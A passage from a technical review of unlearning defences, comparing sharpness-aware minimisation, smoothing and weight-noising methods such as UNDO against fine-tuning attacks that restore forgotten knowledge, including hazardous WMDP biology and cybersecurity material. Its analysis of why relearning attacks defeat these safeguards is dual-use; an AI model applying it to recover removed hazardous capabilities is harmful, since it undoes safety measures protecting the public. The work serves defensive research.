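*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen unlearning methods on TOFU, including NPO with SAM and three of Fan and colleagues' alternatives. The models had to forget 400 questions about 10% of the benchmark's invented authors. The attacker fine-tuned on 20 of these questions with LoRA, and the test measured how much of the correct wording the model reproduced on the others. This resembles the held-out test but is weaker, because the attacker's examples and the test questions can be about the same author.

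These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B. The first column averages four measures of how well the model still knows the forget set. Lower is better in the first and last columns.

| | Knowledge of forget set before attack | Usefulness | Recall after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.348 |
| Weight averaging | 0.300 | 0.338 | 0.349 |
| SAM | 0.762 | 0.599 | 0.414 |
| Randomized smoothing | 0.528 | 0.500 | 0.442 |
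| Curvature penalty | 0.890 | 0.592 | 0.579 |

None of the smoothing methods beats plain NPO after the attack. SAM also does worse than plain NPO on the 3B and 8B models, when the task is to forget fewer authors, and when the attacker fine-tunes all the weights. But the first column undermines the comparison, because the SAM model had hardly forgotten the authors before the attack and was twice as useful as the NPO model. Of the four methods, only weight averaging starts from about the same level as plain NPO, and it makes no difference. For SAM, the experiment mainly shows that those training settings produced little forgetting.

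Yin and colleagues attribute the weakness of all these methods to NPO's training signal, which weakens as forgetting proceeds, a problem smoothing doesn't fix. They add a short second stage of training that keeps pushing the right word further below its strongest rival. On the SAM model, this cut recall after the attack from 0.414 to 0.201, but average usefulness across the fourteen methods fell from 0.27 to 0.11.

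### Forgetting a language

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tests SAM on abilities instead of facts. Its models, pretrained for the study, had to forget Korean while keeping English, or forget multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. The paper measured performance after 40 and 500 steps of relearning. Both SAM and a defence that adds noise to activations deteriorated markedly under the 500-step attack. Only the attack changes between the two measurements, so this is the most direct evidence that SAM's resistance wears off as relearning continues. The task is also hard, because about half of the pretraining data for the language models supported the ability they had to forget.

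The existing methods did better in the paper's more realistic test, which applied seven kinds of attack to Gemma-2-2B on WMDP. The paper's own distillation method was no longer clearly better there than the other defences, which included SAM.

The clearest favourable result from another group comes from *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025), which added SAM to several unlearning methods for image classifiers and then retrained the unlearned classifiers for one epoch. The versions with SAM mostly regained less of what they had forgotten. A variant of SAM that needs less computation, because it takes its perturbation from the optimizer's momentum instead of a second gradient, worked about as well for unlearning. However, the relearning attack was again short, and making a classifier forget some of its training pictures is much simpler than making a language model forget a subject.

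### Why the tests disagree

Attack length explains part of the pattern. SAM does well against short attacks, both in the original tests and on images, and worse against long ones. But longer attacks usually also use more data. Fan and colleagues found that adding forget examples weakened the unlearning faster than adding epochs did. Xiao and colleagues gave their attacker more of both. They report only the best window, so their scores don't show whether the knowledge came back in the first ten epochs or the last ten.

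Nominally identical attacks can give different results. *Distance Is Not Enough* varied the attacker's optimizer in a TOFU attack while keeping the data, learning rate and length fixed. Three of the five settings recovered too little to count as an attack, so a defence tested only against those three would have appeared highly effective.

The base method also matters, but which one resists relearning better varies between experiments. Fan and colleagues got better resistance from NPO with SAM than from RMU with SAM on Zephyr-7B. On Llama-3.1-8B, Xiao and colleagues found the reverse for both WMDP subjects, most clearly on biology, where RMU with SAM recovered to 49.0 and NPO with SAM to 61.9. The two experiments differ in model, attack and training settings, any of which could explain the reversal. Testing the same SAM model against both the short and the long attack would isolate the effect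 of the attack, but none of these papers reports that test.

SAM may also have been poorly tuned in these tests. Most of them come from papers that propose a rival method, and baselines seldom get as much attention as the proposed method. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), which proposes another forget loss, tried NPO with SAM at a radius of 0.01 and could not make it work after a small search over settings. Xiao and colleagues describe a grid search for the number of components their own method removes, chosen for low accuracy after relearning, but their experimental details give no radius for SAM and no comparable search. Still, if other groups cannot tune SAM, it is of limited use to them as a defence. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* found that general performance under NPO with SAM falls to nearly zero if unlearning runs for too long.

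Differences between models before the attack can make a method look worse or better than it is. Papers often report the rise in accuracy under attack, which makes a model look more fragile if it forgot more beforehand. On Years, adding SAM to gradient ascent doubled that rise, from 18.0 points to 37.9, because accuracy before the attack was 25.8 with SAM and 46.1 without it. Both models ended at about 64. Accuracy after the attack better measures what an attacker gets, but it favours methods that lose more general ability. A fair test of SAM would compare models with equal forgetting and equal general ability before the attack. Xiao and colleagues made roughly this comparison for minor-component unlearning, but not for SAM.

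## Does a flat minimum have to resist relearning?

No. A flat minimum limits how much the forget loss can rise close to the unlearned weights, but a fine-tuning attack can travel much further than that, and it follows a loss of its own. The argument from flatness to resistance needs all of the following to hold:

1. The attack keeps the weights within the perturbation radius.
2. The attacker's loss is the forget loss with its sign reversed.
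3. One gradient step finds the worst change within the radius.
4. When the forget loss can rise only a little, only a little knowledge comes back.

Smoothing slows many attacks despite the gap in the argument, so the defences may work for a different reason.

### What flatness guarantees

Suppose an attack moves the weights by $\delta$, a distance $d$ from the unlearned model. Taylor's theorem gives the change in the forget loss as

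$$\ell_f(\theta + \delta) - \ell_f(\theta) = \delta^\top g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top \mathbf{H}\,\delta$$

where $g$ is the gradient at $\theta$ and $\mathbf{H}$ is the Hessian at some point on the line between the two models. The first term is at most the gradient's length times $d$. If $\Lambda$ is the top curvature anywhere on that line, the second is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\Lambda d^2$, so

$$\text{rise} \;\le\; \|g\|_2\, d + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Lambda\, d^2$$

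The bound is informative only when it is below the increase in loss at which the knowledge returns. As an example, suppose the gradient has length 0.1 and the knowledge counts as recovered once the loss has risen by 0.5.

| Distance moved | Bound, top curvature 100 | Bound, top curvature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.015 |
| 0.84 | 35 | 0.43 |

The guarantee holds only to just under a distance of 0.1 when the curvature is 100, but still holds at 0.84 when the curvature is 1. However, $\Lambda$ has to bound the curvature along the whole path, and training for flatness within a distance of 0.01 doesn't limit the curvature at 0.5. High curvature also makes fast recovery possible but not certain, because the attacker may never move the weights in the steep direction.

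By the same algebra, SAM's single gradient step on a quadratic loss falls short of the true worst case by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2(\Lambda - v^\top \mathbf{H} v)$, where $v$ is the gradient's direction. If the top curvature is 100 and the loss doesn't curve along the gradient, this bound is 0.005 at a radius of 0.01, which hardly matters, but 35 at a radius of 0.84. The approximation is good because the radius is so small, but the small radius is also the weakest part of the argument.

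A model can also recover a fact with only a small rise in loss. If a single word in a 500-word passage becomes twenty times more probable, the average log-probability per word changes by only 0.006. In WMDP, the forget set consists of research papers but the test uses multiple-choice questions, so limiting the average loss over the papers only weakly constrains the answers.

### How far an attack moves the weights

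Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by an estimate of that gradient's typical size. One step therefore moves each weight by at most about the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and seven billion weights, the length of the whole step is at most

$$0.00001 \times \sqrt{7 \times 10^9} \approx 0.84$$

That limit is 84 times the radius of 0.01 that Fan and colleagues use. If the attacker uses the full learning rate from the start, the first step comes close to the limit, because the running averages contain only one gradient and so nearly every weight moves by the full learning rate.

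Fan and colleagues' main attacks make at most 60 weight updates. The paper gives learning rates for unlearning, from 0.0000025 to 0.00001, but doesn't give the attack's learning rate, optimizer or batch size. The next table assumes that the attacker uses Adam, one example per step and a learning rate in the same range.

| Steps | Furthest distance at 0.0000025 | Furthest distance at 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
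| 1 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 17 |
| 60 | 13 | 50 |

These are upper limits, which the attack would reach only if every weight moved in the same direction by the maximum amount at each step. If the gradient on each weight changed sign at random between steps, 60 steps at the higher rate would cover a distance of about 6 or 7 instead of 50. Larger batches would also shorten the distance by reducing the number of steps. Rounding can cancel some of the movement too, since a common 16-bit number format cannot record a change of 0.00001 to a weight of 0.02. The figures also depend on the optimizer. Plain gradient descent with a gradient of length 1 would cover at most 0.0006 in 60 steps at the higher rate, though an attacker using it would choose a much larger rate.

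Much of Adam's movement may go in harmless directions, so the slope of the loss gives a fairer comparison than distance. To first order, SAM's perturbation raises the forget loss by $\rho$ times the gradient's length. If the attacker reverses the forget loss, Adam's first step raises it by the learning rate times the sum of the absolute gradients. When the gradient has equal size on $k$ weights and is zero elsewhere, Adam's step raises the loss $\sqrt{k}/1000$ times as much as SAM's perturbation at these settings. So one Adam step raises the loss more than the perturbation SAM trains against, unless the gradient is confined to fewer than about a million of the seven billion weights.

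A defender can't simply raise the radius to match. On the Harry Potter books, a radius of 0.1 already reduced retained knowledge by about a third, and 0.1 is well short of one full Adam step. At a distance of 17, the bound above is about 140 even with a top curvature of 1. Any protection SAM gives against these attacks therefore comes from something other than the worst-case guarantee.

### Whether the attacker climbs the same surface

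The forget loss in gradient ascent is exactly the negative of the attacker's loss, but this isn't true of NPO, which scales down each example's gradient as the example becomes less probable. The amount of scaling depends on the constant $\beta$, for which Fan and colleagues search values between 0.01 and 0.05 on WMDP.

If unlearning makes each word of a 500-word passage $e$ (about 2.7) times less probable, NPO multiplies the passage's gradient by 0.013 when $\beta$ is 0.01, and by about $3 \times 10^{-11}$ when $\beta$ is 0.05. The ordinary training loss has no such factor, so an attacker who fine-tunes on the passage gets its full gradient. At $\beta = 0.05$, the attacker could recover a fifth of the lost log-probability while the NPO loss rose by less than one ten-millionth. The NPO loss is therefore extremely flat here, regardless of how hard the passage is to relearn.

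SAM does not fix this. Its perturbation stays the same length however small the gradient becomes, but the gradient that updates the model is still multiplied by the tiny factor, so the defence has almost no signal for correcting any weakness the perturbation exposes.

RMU's loss is flat for a different reason. It doesn't depend on the layers after its target layer, so with a target at layer 7 of 32, its gradient and curvature are zero for every weight in the last 25 layers. At its minimum, its gradient is zero in the earlier layers too, but the ordinary loss on the forget text can still be steep at the same weights.

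If the match between the two losses matters, SAM should help RMU least, and Fan and colleagues' results on the biology questions fit this. The table cells show unlearning effectiveness after relearning on 20 examples, first without SAM and then with it. The original model scores about 0.36.

| | After one epoch | After three epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.45 → 0.65 | 0.36 → 0.53 |
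| NPO | 0.57 → 0.70 | 0.37 → 0.59 |
| RMU | 0.39 → 0.42 | 0.36 → 0.41 |

Gradient difference, which uses gradient ascent as its forget loss, gains the most from SAM after one epoch. NPO gains more after three epochs, so using gradient ascent can't fully explain the differences. RMU also has less forgetting to protect, since it starts from 0.66 while the other two start from about 0.73. Fan and colleagues attribute RMU's smaller gain to the fact that it changes only three layers. They found that perturbing layers 1 to 7 instead of 5 to 7 made the RMU model more resistant, which suggests that SAM mainly protects the weights it perturbs.

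### Which curvature slows recovery

In the valley picture, the attacker starts at the bottom of the forget loss and climbs out. An appendix by Xiao and colleagues reverses it. Their attacker descends the relearning loss, which has the original model at its lowest point. Let $e_0$ be the distance by which unlearning moved the weights along a direction where the relearning loss has curvature $\lambda$. The slope at that distance is $\lambda e_0$, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ removes a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of what remains:

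$$e_T = (1 - \eta\lambda)^T\, e_0$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and ten steps, a tenfold difference in curvature decides whether the unlearning survives:

| | Curvature 5 | Curvature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement that raises the relearning loss by 1 | 0.63 | 2.0 |
| Displacement left after the attack | 0.1% | 60% |
| Rise in loss left after the attack | 0.0001% | 36% |

The relevant curvature is that of the attacker's loss along the directions in which unlearning moved the weights. Forgetting lasts longer where this loss is flat, but the weights then have to move further to produce the same amount of forgetting. This is one reason to ask whether distance from the original weights predicts resistance. Flatness also doesn't stop the attacker but only delays them, since after 100 steps only 0.6% of the displacement is left even at a curvature of 0.5.

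The formula contains only the product $\eta\lambda$. If a defence made the loss ten times flatter in every direction, an attacker could use a learning rate ten times higher and finish in the same number of steps. The direction with the highest curvature limits the attacker's learning rate, because gradient descent becomes unstable when $\eta$ exceeds 2 divided by that curvature. A defender therefore gains by putting the forgetting in directions that are much flatter than that one. The gain is probably smaller against Adam, which enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients. Xiao and colleagues derive the formula only for ordinary gradient descent.

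They also suggest which directions are steep. Suppose a layer multiplies an input vector $a$ by a weight matrix. Changing the weights that respond to a given direction of $a$ has a large effect if the inputs are usually large in that direction, and almost none if they are close to zero there. Xiao and colleagues approximate the curvature as $\alpha\beta$, where $\alpha$ is the mean squared input along the direction and $\beta$ (unrelated to NPO's constant) is the mean squared gradient along a direction of the layer's output. With $\beta = 0.5$, $\alpha = 10$ and $\alpha = 1$ give the two curvatures in the table.

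This would explain the finding behind minor-component unlearning, that relearning first reverses changes along the directions in which activations vary most. To establish it, they recorded activations in all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B before unlearning, after it and after the attack. For each principal component, they then computed what fraction of unlearning's change the attack had undone. Unlearning made most of its changes along the few components with the highest variance, and the attack often reversed more than 90% of those. Changes along low-variance components survived much better. Their formula for the fraction recovered along component $k$ is

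$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T)$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance and $c$ a constant. An attack long enough to reverse 95% of the change along one component would reverse only 3% along another with a hundredth of the variance.

The pattern held for six unlearning losses and for forget sets cut to a quarter of their size. These measurements deserve more weight than the theorem, which treats the network as linear in its weights, assumes that the attack data vary along the same main directions as the forget set, and gives little derivation for the exponential rate.

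Xiao and colleagues also suggest why some changes might survive even a very long attack. High-variance components reflect what many texts share, such as topic or grammar, so the examples in a batch change the weights in the same direction. Low-variance components differ from text to text, so their updates cancel out. If so, training on some facts would restore the shared part of the others but not the part specific to each, which the held-out relearning test measures.

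They also tested an attacker who trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. Nobody who has the original model needs to attack the unlearned one, but the experiment is a good test of the mechanism. The attack raised accuracy on the held-out cybersecurity questions from 25.2% to 58.6% for the model unlearned with gradient ascent, and from 19.1% to 35.8% for the one unlearned using MLP Breaking with CIR. Accuracy rose only from 25.8% to 28.7% with minor-component unlearning, which steers the forgetting away from the high-variance directions.

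It is less clear where SAM fits. Xiao and colleagues group it with the methods that work mainly along high-variance components, but it isn't among the six losses for which they report the pattern. The algebra suggests SAM may do better than this grouping implies. Near the original model, the forget loss in gradient ascent curves downward, so SAM's extra term shrinks the steps along high-curvature directions instead of enlarging them. Along a direction where the prediction loss has curvature $h$, it multiplies the step by $1 - \rho h/\|g\|_2$. With a radius of 0.01 and a gradient of length 1, a curvature of 50 halves the step and a curvature of 1 shortens it by 1%. SAM would then shift early unlearning toward the directions that relearning reverses slowly, and it could help without reaching a flatter region. Measuring the change along each component with and without SAM would settle this.

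### What plots of the loss can show

The main evidence that SAM flattens any loss surface in these language models is Fan and colleagues' plots of the prediction loss on the forget set. They applied SAM while training on the NPO loss, so the plots don't show the surface that SAM was meant to flatten. This may make the plots more useful for judging an attack, since the attacker usually minimizes the prediction loss.

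A bigger problem is that the plots follow two random directions. In a space of seven billion dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the one an attacker takes is typically about 1/84,000. A random slice therefore shows roughly the average curvature and almost nothing of the steepest direction or the slope. The scale of the plots is also uncertain, because Fan and colleagues describe the directions only as Gaussian vectors. Without rescaling, such a vector has a length of about 84,000, so a hundred-thousandth of it is as long as a full Adam step.

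All five smoothing methods produced visibly smoother plots than plain NPO. On the retain set the plots hardly differed, so the smoothing seems specific to the forgotten material. But the models behind these similar plots held up very differently when Fan and colleagues relearned on 20 examples:

| UE after relearning | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
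| SAM | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Curvature penalty | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Weight averaging | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Randomized smoothing | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

Weight averaging resists relearning about as well as SAM for two epochs, then loses most of its advantage. Without a flatness measurement for each model, we can't tell whether the flatter models resisted relearning for longer. A plot along the straight line from the unlearned weights to the relearned weights would be more useful, because it would follow the overall direction of the attack.

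In image classifiers, *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* reports a case where sharpness did no obvious harm. Its method, Sharp MinMax, divides the weights into two groups. SAM trains one group on the retain set. The other, a small group closely tied to the forget set, learns to forget while the training deliberately *maximizes* sharpness:

$$\min_{\theta_F}\; \ell_f(\theta_F) - \left[\max_{\epsilon}\, \ell_f(\theta_F + \epsilon) - \ell_f(\theta_F)\right]$$

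Sharp MinMax came from the observation that classifiers unlearned without SAM often forgot the chosen images more completely. According to the paper, the method still resists relearning because the attack mostly affects the sharp group of weights and leaves the rest of the model alone. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a sharp forget minimum is the root cause of relearning. But the method also uses SAM on the other weights, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of sharpness.

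### Rescaling the weights

A more basic objection comes from Laurent Dinh and colleagues, who raised it in 2017 against the theory that flat minima make networks more accurate on new data. Rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness without changing its outputs. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, $a$ and $b$, and its forget loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab - 1)^2$, which is zero whenever $ab = 1$.

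| | $a = 1$, $b = 1$ | $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output for input $x$ | $x$ | $x$ |
| Top curvature | 2 | 100 |
| Shortest distance to a loss of 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.10 |

Two networks with identical outputs have identical accuracy, so sharpness measured this way can't by itself explain accuracy. It can affect relearning, however, because the attacker changes the weights, and at a fixed learning rate gradient descent moves faster in the sharper network. This makes the objection worse for the defender, because an attacker who receives the flat network can rescale it into the sharp one before fine-tuning, with almost no compute.

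Rescaling probably explains little of the difference between Fan and colleagues' own models, because the models all start from the same weights and the WMDP runs with NPO last only 125 steps. Smoothing can flatten a loss by making connected weights more similar in size, but this took thousands of steps in the small example that Zhang and colleagues used for zeroth-order training.

The standard reply is to use adaptive sharpness, which measures each perturbation relative to the size of the weight it changes. The two networks in the table are equally sharp by this measure. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* tested both ordinary and adaptive SAM and found little difference between them. Its score combines forgetting with accuracy on retained and new pictures. For unlearning by the equivalent of gradient difference, the ImageNet scores were 83.8 without SAM, 84.6 with ordinary SAM and 84.8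 with adaptive SAM. The corresponding CIFAR-100 scores were 81.8, 83.5 and 83.1.

Correcting for scale has not made sharpness a reliable predictor of accuracy either. In 2023, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues compared adaptive sharpness with accuracy across many modern networks and found no strong correlation. Sharpness often correlated instead with training settings such as the learning rate. Sharpness might still predict resistance to relearning, but testing that would require measuring both for each unlearned model.

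### Separating flatness from other properties

*Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners* (Liang and Li, 2025) found that networks forget chosen examples more cleanly after grokking than before it. Grokking is a delayed jump in a network's accuracy on new data, long after it has memorized its training set. Grokked networks also tend to sit in flatter regions, so Liang and Li tried to find out how much flatness contributes on its own by adding a third network, trained with SAM but without grokking.

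The test used photographs of house numbers and two unlearning methods: gradient ascent, and a method that combines ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The table shows accuracy on the forget set afterwards; lower is better.

| Method and share to forget | Before grokking | SAM | After grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 15% | 11.8 | 8.7 | 6.4 |
| Gradient ascent, 30% | 12.7 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
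| Combined method, 15% | 17.4 | 13.6 | 12.0 |
| Combined method, 30% | 6.1 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

SAM achieves between a third and 70% of the improvement from grokking. Liang and Li attribute the rest to a change in the network's internal organization. Before grokking, the gradients on the forget and retain sets point in almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.999). Afterwards the similarity is 0.426, so unlearning interferes less with everything else the network has learned.

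The evidence is thin. Liang and Li write that the grokked network beats the SAM network on every measure, but with the combined method and 30% of the data to forget, the SAM network is more accurate on new pictures, at 17.8% against 16.4%. Both figures are very low, and no network in the comparison keeps more than 57% accuracy on the retained data. In a further control, networks that Liang and Li describe as accurate and locally flat also forgot poorly. But that flatness concerns how the output responds to changes in the input, not how the loss responds to changes in the weights.

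The experiment also measures how easily a network forgets, but does not test a relearning attack afterwards. The separation that makes forgetting clean could even help an attacker restore the forgotten examples without disturbing the rest of the network.

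## Does moving or noising the weights for good work better than flattening?

Lasting damage to the weights can resist relearning better than flattening the loss does, but it takes more compute, and experiments have not yet shown this advantage on hazardous knowledge. The clearest gains come from *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, whose method damages the weights of an unlearned model and then retrains only the wanted abilities. Small models that unlearned Korean or multiplication this way resisted the same 500-step relearning attack that eroded SAM's unlearning.

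Lasting noise is meant to destroy information in the weights, and it stays there when training resumes, unlike the temporary noise in randomized smoothing. Other methods get a similar effect by shrinking the weights or pushing them away from their original values.

### Relearning from data the model was allowed to keep

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch without the forget set. The retrained model provides an exact standard for how an unlearned model should behave, which is rarely available for language models. In the main experiment, they tried to make a network with about 11 million weights forget 500 airplane photographs from CIFAR-10. They chose atypical photographs because a network usually recognizes an ordinary airplane even if it never trained on that picture. The retrained network classifies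 about half of the atypical ones correctly.

The attack fine-tuned the unlearned network for ten epochs on the retain set, together with 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten pictures. Accuracy was measured only on forgotten pictures that the attacker didn't have. Several unlearning methods had lowered this accuracy to around 50%, as they should. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone then raised it to nearly 100%. The retrained network stayed at about 50% under the same attack, so the recovered accuracy must have come from information left in the unlearned weights.

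An ordinary privacy test did not reveal this. The test uses a network's loss on a picture to predict whether that picture was in the training data. Its accuracy was 51.6% for SCRUB, one of the methods that failed, and 52.2% for the retrained network, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The attack also worked somewhat better with pictures from the retain set than with new pictures of the same kind, especially when the attacker had few of the forgotten pictures. An outsider without the original training data would therefore get slightly worse results than these.

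### Moving away from the original weights

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for a property of the weights that predicts which methods fail. Candidates included the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned weights, and the loss barrier between them, which they tested for by mixing the two sets of weights in varying proportions and checking whether accuracy collapsed. SCRUB moved the weights only a short distance and had no barrier, while the retrained network had a clear one. In general, methods that moved the weights further resisted relearning better.

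They then built three methods to increase the separation:

- Weight Distortion adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set. For 11 million weights, the noise has a length of about 66.
- Weight Dist Reg rewards distance directly. With $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $\mu$ for the strength of the reward, it minimizes $\ell_r(\theta) - \mu\,\|\theta - \theta_0\|_2$.
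- Connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT) raises the loss at the midpoint between the original and current weights, while keeping the retain loss low at the current weights.

Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg resisted relearning much better than the existing methods. The next table compares Weight Distortion with plain fine-tuning on the retain set with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The attacker again used only retain data. All figures are percentages.

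| | Unlearning epochs | Forget accuracy, before → after attack | Test accuracy, before → after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 1 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 93.8 → 93.7 |
| Weight decay | 100 | 41.8 → 66.1 | 88.2 → 92.8 |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 43.5 → 61.1 | 84.5 → 90.1 |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 45.8 → 58.6 | 86.0 → 89.6 |

Adding noise to the weights achieves in one epoch what weight decay takes a hundred epochs to do. It also lowers test accuracy by eight or nine points, and further fine-tuning recovers only part of that loss. Siddiqui and colleagues found the same trade-off across methods, with those most resistant to relearning scoring lowest on new images.

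The results were more mixed in other tests. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, the retain-only attack left forget accuracy at 93.4% for SCRUB, 78.9% for Weight Distortion and 73.9% for Weight Dist Reg, compared with 63.5% for the retrained network. Weight Dist Reg had hardly forgotten anything even before the attack, when its forget accuracy was 84.4%. On a network with twice as many weights, the data it had forgotten became easy to relearn, which the paper attributes to reusing the smaller network's settings.

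CBFT produced a high barrier but a short distance, and it resisted relearning less well than the other two methods on CIFAR-10. The researchers concluded that distance is the better predictor, although CBFT did well on CIFAR-100.

Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg don't use the forget set. The model loses whatever training on the retain data doesn't restore, which is fine when the retain set is the other 99% of the training data. For a language model, that would mean most of the pretraining corpus with the hazardous subject filtered out. A developer with that corpus and the compute to train on it could train a new model anyway.

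### Damage and repair: UNDO

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* avoids this problem by distilling an unlearned model, which means training a second model, the student, to reproduce its output probabilities. The student doesn't need labels, so the text can be an unsorted sample of the pretraining data. When the text is about the forgotten subject, the unlearned model's outputs give the student no useful information about it.

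One experiment in the paper shows why the student's starting weights matter. The teacher was a small language model that had never been trained on Korean. One student started from a model that had been trained on Korean and another from random weights, and both learned to match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly on both Korean and English text. The researchers then fine-tuned all three models on Korean. The student that started from the Korean-trained model relearned Korean quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the teacher. The same happened with multiplication and division.

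This counts against any defence that trains only on outputs, because even a model that perfectly imitated one that never learned the material still had the material in its weights. It doesn't strictly rule out that flatness helps, since two models with the same outputs can differ in the curvature of their loss. But it suggests that a defender should pay attention to where the weights started.

Distilling into random weights costs nearly as much as training a new model. UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) is a cheaper compromise:

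1. Unlearn with an ordinary method, giving weights $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$.
2. Damage a copy of those weights.
3. Distil the undamaged unlearned model into the damaged copy, until the copy recovers at least 95% of its teacher's performance on the retained ability or has gone through the pretraining data once.

The damage in step 2 follows the formula

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

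where $N$ is a random draw of the kind used to start a new network, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to give up, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the student starts from scratch. The main comparisons use $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, which keeps 40% of each weight and adds noise at 6% of its usual starting size.

UNDO mostly shrinks the weights. The noise scale mattered little, and for WMDP the researchers set it to zero. Shrinking every weight by the same factor destroys no information, because anyone can multiply the weights back up. If a version without noise removes knowledge permanently, it must do so during the repair, when distillation rewrites the shrunken weights. The shrinking probably helps because it forces distillation to change the weights so much.

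Raising $\alpha$ makes the removed capability harder to relearn but lengthens the repair. The paper puts resistance on a scale from 0, for unlearning alone, to 1, for a model trained on perfectly filtered data. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in line with compute, and an $\alpha$ of 0.2 made a visible difference. For arithmetic, the gains only became meaningful at an $\alpha$ of about 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched the model trained on filtered data with 60 to 80% of the compute and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

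A distilled model can't be much better than its teacher. After unlearning with RMU, accuracy was 62% on the arithmetic operations to be kept and 6.8% on those to be forgotten. A method that trains for maximally uncertain answers did better, with 80% and 1.3%. Distilling from the RMU model gave correspondingly weaker results.

On WMDP, with Gemma-2-2B and a gentler $\alpha$ of 0.25, UNDO made biology and cybersecurity knowledge harder to relearn, whichever of the two base methods it was applied to. But it lowered MMLU by 4.88% on average, which left it with no clear lead over the other defences. The researchers suspect that they repaired the model too little, because they distilled on an amount of text equal to 0.015% of the original corpus. This explanation is plausible, and a large developer could test it. For a developer who already distils big models into smaller ones to save running costs,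 unlearning the big model first would add very little cost.

### Noise at every step

UNDO damages the weights once. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, add a small dose of damage at every training step instead. They start from a measure of how long relearning takes. If an attacker fine-tunes for $K$ steps, the relearning convergence delay adds up the excess error on the forget set at each one:

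$$\mathrm{RCD} = \sum_{t=0}^{K}\left[\Phi(\theta_t) - \Phi^*\right]$$

Here $\Phi(\theta_t)$ is the error after $t$ steps and $\Phi^*$ is the error of a model fully trained on the forget set. A model scores high if it starts out worse or recovers more slowly. For a convex loss and an attacker who uses gradient descent with the right step size, they prove that the delay is at most

$$\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}} \times \left(\text{excess loss before the attack}\right)$$

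where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss on the forget set. Their ratio is called the condition number.

The formula fits poorly with the flatness argument, because making the loss ten times flatter in every direction leaves the ratio unchanged. It also gives only an upper bound on the delay. For example, suppose the loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, the attacker uses a step size of 0.01, and unlearning raised the loss by 1. If unlearning moved the weights in the steep direction, one step undoes it and the delay is 1. If it moved them in the shallow direction, each step removes about 2% of the excess loss and the delay is about 50. The upper bound is 100 in both cases. Raising the condition number therefore doesn't help the defender if unlearning moved the weights in the steep direction.

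Random initial weights tend to have a high condition number, so Tran and Woo pull the model back toward them. With $g_r$ and $g_f$ for the gradients of the prediction loss on the retain and forget sets, each update is

$$\theta_t = \alpha\,\theta_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,N - \eta\, g_r + c\,\eta\, g_f$$

Here $\alpha$ means the opposite of what it does in UNDO, so a value near 1 keeps almost all of the old weights. The retain gradient repairs the damage as it happens, and the last term is gradient ascent on the forget set at a reduced rate.

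Adding noise to the weights worked well in image classifiers. When a network had to forget a random 30% of its training pictures, the version with noise but no ascent ended with 50.8% accuracy on them, close to the 47.0% of a retrained network. Plain fine-tuning left accuracy at 60.9%. The noisy versions were also slow to relearn when the attacker used gradient descent.

They then tried to remove nudity from the image generator Stable Diffusion, using Adam for the relearning because gradient descent alone can't train the model. Adding noise to two existing methods cut the nudity score from 0.413 to 0.224 and from 0.500 to 0.272, but it also made nudity slightly easier to relearn. The relearning delay fell from 538 to 524 and from 530 to 525. Combining noise with ascent reduced it further, to 517 and 507.

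Tran and Woo attribute the reversal to Adam. This fits their bound, since Adam evens out much of the difference between steep and shallow directions. Attacks on language models usually use Adam or a similar optimizer, so a delay measured with gradient descent is a poor predictor of the delay in those attacks.

### Whether distance explains the resistance

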